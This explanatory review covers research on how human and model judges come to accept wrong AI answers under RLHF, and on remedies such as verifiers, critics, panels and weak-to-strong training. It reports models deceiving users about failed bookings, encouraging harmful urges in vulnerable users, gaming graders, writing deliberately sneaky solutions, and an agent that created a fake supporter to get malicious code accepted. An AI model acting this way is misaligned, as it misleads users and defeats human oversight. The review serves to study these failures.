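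Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward: the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then made several changes at once. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and they instructed the reward model to look for evidence and distrust unverified quotations. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

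To isolate the effect of the missing text, the critics reran the new set-up with shortened passages for the model and none for the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on access to the passage. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the missing text was supposed to cause that decline. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed the decline, and the critics didn't find out which. They take its disappearance as a sign that the original result is fragile.

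They acknowledge that their own evidence is limited. They reran only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. Each run used eight high-end processors for about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget.

### The reply and what survives

The forum version of the critique (2025) includes a reply from the original authors. They describe the experiment as a model organism, meaning a system built with a particular flaw so that researchers can study its effects. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, but the deception of human evaluators was not. They never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such.

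They also defend the set-up as realistic. Real evaluators often can't check a long article in the time they have, and withholding the passage from the reward model simulates this. Khan and colleagues' judges hadn't seen the story either. Shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and although the largest AI companies may be able to afford long ones, many others can't. The authors accept that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

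The comparison with Khan and colleagues is weak, because their judges could see which quotations were genuine and in many sessions heard from an opposing debater. A reward model with neither kind of help is much easier to fool. Chandna and colleagues also object that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these supposed design choices. That is slightly unfair, since a table in its appendix lists what the reward models received and omits the passage. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission or mention the shortened passages, and it says that it studies "a standard RLHF pipeline", so a reader would not have guessed that the model was missing most of the text.

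The critique doesn't invalidate the human verdicts. People with the passage in front of them and money at stake accepted far more wrong answers after the model's training than before. The experiment therefore still shows that if a model optimises its arguments for a scorer that can't check them, the arguments can also fool people who have some chance of checking. This result wasn't guaranteed, because the model might have learned tricks that work on a reward model but look absurd to a person. However, the experiment no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF produces this effect, and the figure of about 24 points is a poor estimate of what would happen in a well-run system.

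The critics' rerun measured accuracy, while Wen and colleagues' main result concerns $f$, so the rerun doesn't show that wrong explanations stop becoming more convincing once the training is repaired. Accuracy and $f$ can rise together, since a reward model may score correct answers above wrong ones and still score the most plausible wrong answers above the rest. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has shown those wrong answers to human judges.

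The repair would reduce the number of accepted errors even if evaluators believed everything the repaired model wrote. The original model was wrong about half the time after training with the Chatbot Arena reward, and evaluators accepted 70% of its errors, or roughly 35 per 100 questions. The repaired model makes only 28 errors per 100 questions.

The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, because longer ones could be cut off before the end. But in the forum version they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They made only a few exploratory checks of this setting and didn't rerun the training.

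The programming experiment's result has a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on these faults. The reward measured whether a program passed two easy tests, and evaluators mostly relied on a few easy tests of their own, so training produced programs that also passed the evaluators' tests. This is a believable account of how optimising for a weak check defeats a similar human check. But the reward used no human feedback, and the evaluators judged programs without explanations. The stronger half of the study is therefore more about wrong answers that look right than about persuasive explanations.

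### Training models to be easy to check

A developer who knows the correct answers can also train a model to make its errors easier to spot. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct.

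Rewarding a model for correct answers instead of human approval can still make its solutions harder to judge. A prover trained only to reach the right answer became very good at the task, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on, most of all on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. This training doesn't teach a model to persuade, but it doesn't teach it to explain clearly either. Wen and colleagues' comparison models, which were also trained on correctness, had less of this problem, perhaps because their training didn't lead to such long solutions.

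The alternative is a game played over several rounds. Each round starts by training a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, so that it can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Depending on its prompt, the prover is then meant to write either correct solutions (the "helpful" role) or wrong ones (the "sneaky" role) that the verifier will rate as correct. The next verifier trains on both kinds, so it learns to reject the latest convincing wrong solutions.

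The reward that worked best depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. An unconvincing solution always earns a penalty, even if it fits the role. When Kirchner and colleagues instead put correctness first, the two roles seemed to drift into different writing styles. The verifier could then tell which role had written a solution by its style and had little need to look for mistakes.

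To test whether this helped people, the researchers gave 75 human judges up to 45 seconds to assess each solution and collected 15,983 verdicts. They showed equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, so a rise in accuracy means a wider discrimination gap. Over the rounds of training, judges assessed the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and it solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

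This is good evidence that post-training doesn't have to make errors harder to catch. It also shows that human judges and small models can share some weaknesses, since nobody trained the prover on human verdicts. But the judges only returned to their starting performance, and the problems were easy enough for many people to solve themselves. Kirchner and colleagues also left out about a third of the problems in each round because the prover always got them right or always got them wrong.

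The sneaky prover shows that the same method can also make wrong answers more convincing. In an early round, when asked how many glasses of lemonade remained unsold, it wrote several paragraphs about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's family. In a later round, it had to work out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution was orderly except for one step, where it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and the rest of the calculation followed correctly.

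In a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed, ten judges were less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. Practice could also have affected the trend, but only by making later solutions easier to judge. Overall, the judges labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly.

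Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, which is the closest of their experiments to ordinary RLHF. In each round, they trained the prover against a fixed verifier until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, and the verifier still rated them highly. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to exploit, and larger verifiers needed fewer rounds. In the flawed pilot, though, this version of the training made no significant difference to human accuracy.

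The relative size of the two models also mattered. The game worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was ten times smaller than that range, the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could easily predict its mistakes. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have solved both problems.

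The method requires known answers during training. Developers would have to hope that the model also writes checkable solutions to questions whose answers they don't know, and Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

### Feedback from users

Developers can also collect approval from ordinary users for free, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. But a conversation reveals a lot about the user, so a model trained on user feedback may learn tricks that work only on certain users.

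The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In one of four settings, the model tried to book a ticket with software that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. This setting is the closest of the four to the question of false positives, because the user approves of a false statement they can't check.

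In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as returning to drugs. Some users, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, rewarded the model for encouraging these urges. The model learned to encourage them even when they made up only 2% of users. It continued to give the other 98% sensible advice because they rewarded that.

This kind of targeting can be hard to see in an average. Suppose training raises the false positive rate from 20% to 100% for one user in fifty and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The overall $f$ rises only from 20% to 21.6%. Most of the experiments described so far would be far too small to detect that increase. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that their models often scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training.

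Neither of the two remedies tested fully worked. Mixing in safety data, even as much as three quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. The filter removed the obvious deception, but training still rewarded a subtler kind, much as it does with limited human judges in the theory.

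Training also changed how the models explained themselves. When the researchers let a trained therapy model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. Training had neither used nor rewarded such reasoning. If this happens more widely, a judge who asks a model to explain a bad answer may get a rationale that looks sincere but came after the decision and had little to do with it.

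The same behaviour emerged in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues included no real users, partly for ethical reasons, and they chose settings where they expected problems. They cite Wen and colleagues' human study in support of their results, but that study is now in doubt, so some of their support is too. Their experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable users if such a group exists. It is not yet known how many real users would reward a model for misleading them, or in what circumstances.

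### Models that try to please the grader

In these experiments, a model could learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses without representing that a judge existed. Evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning can also produce models that infer what the grader (whatever scores their output, often another program) rewards, and act on it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

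Such examples are hard to interpret, because a capable model may treat a statement in its prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI therefore used further training to change what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy implied that graders reward a certain style of code, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

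The measure, which they call the grader gap, is how often the first copy uses the style in question minus how often the second does. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points, and the model follows the grader more than the other party. If it followed the other party instead, the gap would be negative. Setting the two parties against each other matters because a model that only copied whatever style the documents mentioned should be no more likely to follow the grader than the other party.

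The researchers applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention graders, the gap stayed small and changed much less. So the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to any authority it had read about.

Tests of honesty showed the same pattern. In one, a model had to promise not to use a tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it would suffer negative consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator. What the model believed about the grader had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's.

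To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. This training raised the average grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 33 points to 86 on one coding style. The gap changed far less for the other model, Kimi K2.5, but its training had also been less successful at making it cheat. The method therefore seems to measure something real, although it relies on models treating invented documents as real, and more capable models may not.

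*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for the trend, using a toy mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward on every kind of task, while a habit that suits one kind earns reward only there. In the toy model, if training is varied enough, reward-seeking comes to dominate even when it is very rare at first.

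Neither the toy model nor Højmark and colleagues' experiments measure whether people accept wrong rationales. A reward-seeking model might well become more accurate if its grader checks answers properly. The danger comes from graders with known blind spots. Ordinary training can reinforce arguments that judges fail to check only after the model happens to produce them. A reward-seeking model could work out for itself what a hurried judge will overlook, even on kinds of question that never came up in training.

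Researchers could test this by combining the two kinds of experiment. They could teach one copy of a model that graders reward convincing explanations and another that graders reward only correct answers. They could then show human judges the wrong answers both copies give to the same questions. If judges accept more of the first copy's wrong answers, and the difference grows in later stages of training, then reward-seeking makes wrong explanations more persuasive.

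## How accepted errors limit what human feedback can teach

A model trained on human approval can learn which answers are right only if judges accept right and wrong answers at different rates. If judges accept both equally often, approval can still teach the model to write in ways people like, but not to answer correctly.

### What approval rewards

Suppose a model earns 1 for every answer the judge accepts and 0 for every answer the judge rejects. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

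$$R = pt + (1-p)f = f + p\,(t-f)$$

Each extra percentage point of accuracy therefore adds $t - f$ points of reward. With a perfect judge, it adds a full point. With a judge who accepts 80% of right answers ($t$) and 41% of wrong ones ($f$), it adds 0.39 points, and if the judge accepts 65% of wrong answers, it adds only 0.15. Wen and colleagues measured false positive rates of 41% before RLHF and 65% after it with one of their reward models. The 80% is a generous assumption, since their judges ended up doing worse than chance. When $f$ equals $t$, greater accuracy adds no reward, and when $f$ exceeds $t$, it reduces reward.

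The model can also raise its reward by making its wrong answers more persuasive. Each extra point of $f$ adds $1 - p$ points of reward. If the model is right half the time and $f$ is 41%, a point of persuasiveness on wrong answers adds 0.50 points, more than the 0.39 that a point of accuracy adds. If the model is right 90% of the time, a point of persuasiveness adds only 0.10. What the model learns depends on how hard each kind of improvement is, but becoming more persuasive also reduces the reward for accuracy. Once $f$ has risen to 65%, a point of accuracy adds less than half as much as it did at 41%.

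### How many approved answers are right

For someone who uses only the answers that judges approve, what matters is the share of those answers that are correct:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $t$ still at 80%, this gives:

| Model's accuracy ($p$) | Approved answers that are right, $f$ = 41% | Approved answers that are right, $f$ = 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 55% |
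| 70% | 82% | 74% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% |

A more accurate model can make up for a more easily fooled judge. Here, raising accuracy from 50% to about 61% would offset the whole increase in $f$. But in the bottom right cell, the judge contributes very little, since accepting everything would have given 90%.

Developers sometimes train a model on its own approved answers. If each round of training makes the model exactly as accurate as those answers, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by $t/f$. Going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes four rounds when $f$ is 41% and eleven when it is 65%, so a higher $f$ slows learning but doesn't stop it.

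*Rate or Fate?* reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. If $q$ is the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong, the simplest version of its model is

$$\frac{dq}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

where $\tau$ is training time, $\eta$ sets the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $t - f$ is positive, errors decline towards zero. Halving the gap from 100 points to 50 roughly doubles the training needed. The researchers tested the prediction by adding random grading errors while they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Accuracy on new problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. (If the model never produces a right answer to a question, there is nothing to reinforce, however good the grader is.)

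### One convincing error can be enough

That reassuring result assumes that the grader accepts every kind of wrong answer to a question equally often, but persuasive explanations would lead the grader to accept some kinds more often than others.

Suppose half of a model's answers to some question are right, 45% are crudely wrong and 5% are wrong but very convincing. Judges accept 80% of the right answers, 10% of the crude errors and 95% of the convincing ones. The overall $f$ is only 18.5%, and the gap is large, at 61.5 points. Suppose we then train the model repeatedly on its approved answers, as before.

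| Rounds of training | Right | Crudely wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 49% |
| 2 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 81% |
| 10 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 85% |
| 20 | 24% | 0% | 76% | 91% |

At first the model improves a lot, because training removes the crude errors. After that, judges are choosing only between right answers and convincing wrong ones, and they choose the convincing wrong ones. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only approval would see steady progress. Shapira and colleagues describe this reversal in their theory of RLHF.

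So the average gap at the start of training isn't enough to predict where training will end. In this example, the outcome depends on whether judges accept *any* kind of wrong answer more often than right ones, and whether the model ever produces that kind of answer. A small test of $f$ could easily miss an error that makes up 5% of the answers.

### Why more judges may not help

An obvious remedy is to have several people judge each answer. If their errors are independent, the effect depends on how many of them have to agree:

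| Rule | Right answers accepted (each judge 80%) | Wrong answers accepted (each judge 41%) | Wrong answers accepted (each judge 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 41% | 65% |
| Majority of 5 | 94% | 33% | 76% |
| Majority of 25 | nearly 100% | 18% | 94% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 74% | 9% | 43% |

A majority vote exaggerates whichever way most judges lean. If each judge accepts 41% of wrong answers, voting lowers $f$, but if each accepts 65%, voting raises it. In the second case $t$ rises too, so the gap between $t$ and $f$ grows slightly with five judges, from 15 points to 18. With 25 judges, it shrinks to 6 points.

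A stricter rule that requires four of the five judges to accept doubles the gap to 31 points. A panel of 100 independent judges that requires 73 to accept would accept about 97% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones. In principle, then, enough independent judges can tell right answers from wrong ones if $t$ is higher than $f$ and someone knows roughly what both are and sets the threshold between them.

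The main problem is the assumption that judges err independently, because a persuasive explanation is likely to fool many people for the same reason. Suppose that 30 of every 100 wrong answers fool everyone, and that each judge accepts any of the other 70 with a probability of 16%. A single judge has an $f$ of 41%, as before, but no panel can get below 30%, whatever its size or threshold. Khan and colleagues found that repeated votes by a model judge helped in debate but not in consultancy, which is consistent with judges sharing errors.

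Labelling more questions doesn't remove errors that judges share. It gives a more precise estimate of what people approve of, so a reward model with unlimited data could learn to reproduce their mistakes perfectly.

### A model can outperform its labels

A trained model may still be better than its judges. With $p$ at 50%, $t$ at 80% and $f$ at 65%, a single verdict is correct only 57.5% of the time. More verdicts on the same question help only to the extent that the judges' errors differ. But a model learns from many questions, and if the errors follow no pattern it can learn, it may learn the correct rule anyway.

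Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in place of human judges. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

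$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In a test with photographs, for instance, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels, or about 42%.

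On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a far weaker model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% from supervisors closer to their own size. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of ChatGPT's responses people preferred, which is the task a reward model performs in RLHF.

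Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model often already knows how to do a task and needs the labels only to bring this knowledge out. They found that students were surprisingly bad at copying their supervisors' mistakes, and the largest students copied them least. Encouraging students to trust their own confident answers over the labels raised the median recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. This didn't help everywhere.

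The benefit may depend on stopping training early enough. With unlimited labels, a student that simply fits them should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, errors included, and so do no better than the supervisor. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student finished its first pass through the data.

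Later theory supports this. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse small image-recognition networks and find that, with abundant data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training too long on weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that can learn exactly the same rules as its teacher. Even this student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly from a limited number of labels.

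### Why predictable errors are the hard case

Suppose 20% of a judge's labels are wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule explains them, and the rule that fits the labels best is still the correct one, which matches 80% of them. If instead the judge is wrong exactly when a false answer comes with invented quotations, the labels are still 80% accurate, but the rule "accept it if it is right or has quotations" fits all of them. A student model that learns this rule will accept every false answer with invented quotations.

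Burns and colleagues compared these two kinds of error in simplified experiments. In one experiment, the labels were correct answers with random noise added, which a student can't predict. In another, the labels came from a model that used some of the student's own internal features, so the student could imitate its errors perfectly. Students generalised better when the errors were hard to imitate.

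*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality from earlier work that makes the same point:

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{misfit} - \varepsilon)$$

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from its teacher's labels, and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder that has to be small for the result to be useful. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

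The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A careless judge who makes random mistakes could therefore teach a model more than a careful judge who is always persuaded by official-sounding statistics.

Two papers propose partial remedies. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes training the student a second time on the examples it is most confident about, using a method less sensitive to wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had tried that method without selecting confident examples and found no improvement. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to predict which labels are trustworthy. It notes that students with weak supervisors still generally perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and that confidently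 wrong labels are especially damaging when new questions differ from the training data.

Human judges' errors may be harder for a model to overcome than those of the small models in these experiments. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The experiments also did not include reinforcement learning. In RLHF, the model writes the answers and learns from the judges' verdicts, so its errors can shift towards whatever judges accept. A student that filters out a fixed set of labelling errors might still learn errors that training keeps selecting for.

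### Making each judgement worth more

A change in how people judge answers helps if it widens $t - f$. Lowering $f$ doesn't guarantee that, because a judge who rejects everything has an $f$ of zero but also a $t$ of zero.

A critic can widen the gap between $t$ and $f$ by pointing out errors the judge would miss. In 2022, Saunders and others proposed having models write such critiques for human evaluators. The best recent evidence comes from model judges. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic lowered $f$ by more than 20 points for three pairs of models without lowering $t$. But in the two Qwen pairs and the gpt-oss pair, the ones with recall reported separately, the judge reached the right verdict less often when the critic was wrong than when it was right. Recall fell from 0.90 to 0.56 for the gpt-oss judge and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smallest Qwen judge. It fell most for the larger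 Qwen judge. If that judge's rates held generally, it would score about 0.83 with a critic that is right 90% of the time and 0.71 with one that is right 60% of the time.

This makes the critic's accuracy a new limit. The critic and judge always came from the same family of models, so they may have had the same blind spots. Elasky and colleagues don't yet know what would happen if developers trained models against such a judge. They plan to penalise both the adviser and the critic when the two agree on a wrong answer, but that requires another way to find out that the answer is wrong.

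Giving judges more time costs labels, but it could be a good trade. The number of verdicts needed to show that judges favour right answers is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{t(1-t) + f(1-f)}{(t-f)^2}$$

With $t$ at 80%, lowering $f$ from 65% to 41% reduces the number of verdicts needed by a factor of about 6.5. A developer could therefore spend six times as long on each verdict and still spend less time in total. If the judges share their errors, careful verdicts are even more valuable, because no number of quick ones can replace them.

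It is less clear whether extra time lowers $f$ that much. Recchia and colleagues' participants researched answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that people who rated their own expertise higher knew more of the answers but were no harder to persuade. Time and expertise probably help most when judges can use them to find evidence that the adviser didn't choose.

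Feedback can raise or lower $f$. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, it made judges warier of an adviser that had been wrong and more trusting of one that had been right. Developers can also mix in questions with known answers to estimate $t$ and $f$, set a sensible threshold for a panel, and notice if the gap between $t$ and $f$ shrinks while approval rises. These estimates will be too optimistic if the questions with known answers are easier than the rest.

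### When the model is much stronger than its overseer

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to predict how well oversight will work as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees grows. They had many models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary. In debate, the overseer is a judge who can't see the source text. In the other three, the overseer looks for a saboteur in a group of players, a hidden flaw in a program, or signs that an AI is trying to escape from a fictional company. They then compared each model's success in each game with its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

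In debates about questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges were right more often, but the debaters' strength made almost no difference to the judges' accuracy. That result is better than if $f$ rose with the adviser's ability, but less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' finding that stronger debaters make judges more accurate.

In the programming game, more capable adversaries won more often, but only because more of their flaws worked, meaning that the program passed its normal tests and failed on an input the adversary had chosen. Among the flaws that worked, those written by more capable models escaped detection no more often than those written by less capable models. Engels and colleagues removed all comments from the programs, so the game did not test the persuasiveness of explanations, but it shows that greater ability can increase the number of dangerous errors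 without making each one harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues also calculate what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed. For a total difference of 400 rating points, which means that people would prefer the stronger model's responses about 91% of the time, they estimate these chances of success with the best number of steps:

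| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the saboteur | 13.5% |
| Finding the hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Preventing the escape | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher score of 51.7% isn't directly comparable with the other games' scores, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. If 51.7% were a single judge's accuracy, the discrimination gap would be only 3.4 points.

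These figures extrapolate from fitted trends. The judges were models, and the adversaries had been instructed to deceive rather than having learned to in training. Chatbot Arena ratings also record human approval, which makes them an awkward measure of ability here. The general lesson is still plausible, since a chain of overseers needs each step to be very reliable. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed together only 59% of the time.

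### Training for high scores

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and develop the idea of debate, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, described RLHF as a temporary fix because it gives models an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). As models become more complex, they are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

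One of Christiano's examples comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project, and a human maintainer had to decide whether to accept it. According to Field, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and argued that the request to add the code was reasonable. Agreement among several people is good evidence only if they reached their opinions separately, but here the agent had created the supposed user who agreed with it.

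This case doesn't show how often such tactics work, and the forecast of a takeover depends on much more than the weaknesses of human feedback. The narrower claim about high scores has better support because it follows from the reward equation whenever judges accept some wrong answers. Højmark and colleagues also found that a model can follow its grader more closely as training continues.

The main alternative is to rely less on human judgement. If a program can check an answer, a persuasive explanation can't change the verdict. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make this case for some safety research. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, and used public tests to decide which methods worked. The best methods also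 did well on a test the agents hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

Automatic checks have false positives too. *Rate or Fate?* warns that tests tend to cover less of what matters as programming problems get harder, until passing them may be almost no evidence that a program is correct. Elasky and colleagues abandoned three sets of problems because too many of the supplied answers were wrong, including APPS, which Wen and colleagues had used. A faulty test also makes the same mistake every time, and consistent errors are the easiest for a model to learn. But people can take their time inspecting a test and correct it once for every answer it will check, whereas a human judge can be fooled by each new explanation.

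In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as saying that better graders and fixes for models that game them will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise limit their argument to failures that existing tests can measure. For tasks that are hard to supervise, they cite a warning by Bowkis and others (2026) that flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed.

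Checkable tasks would help more if the accuracy models learned from them carried over to tasks nobody can check. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.
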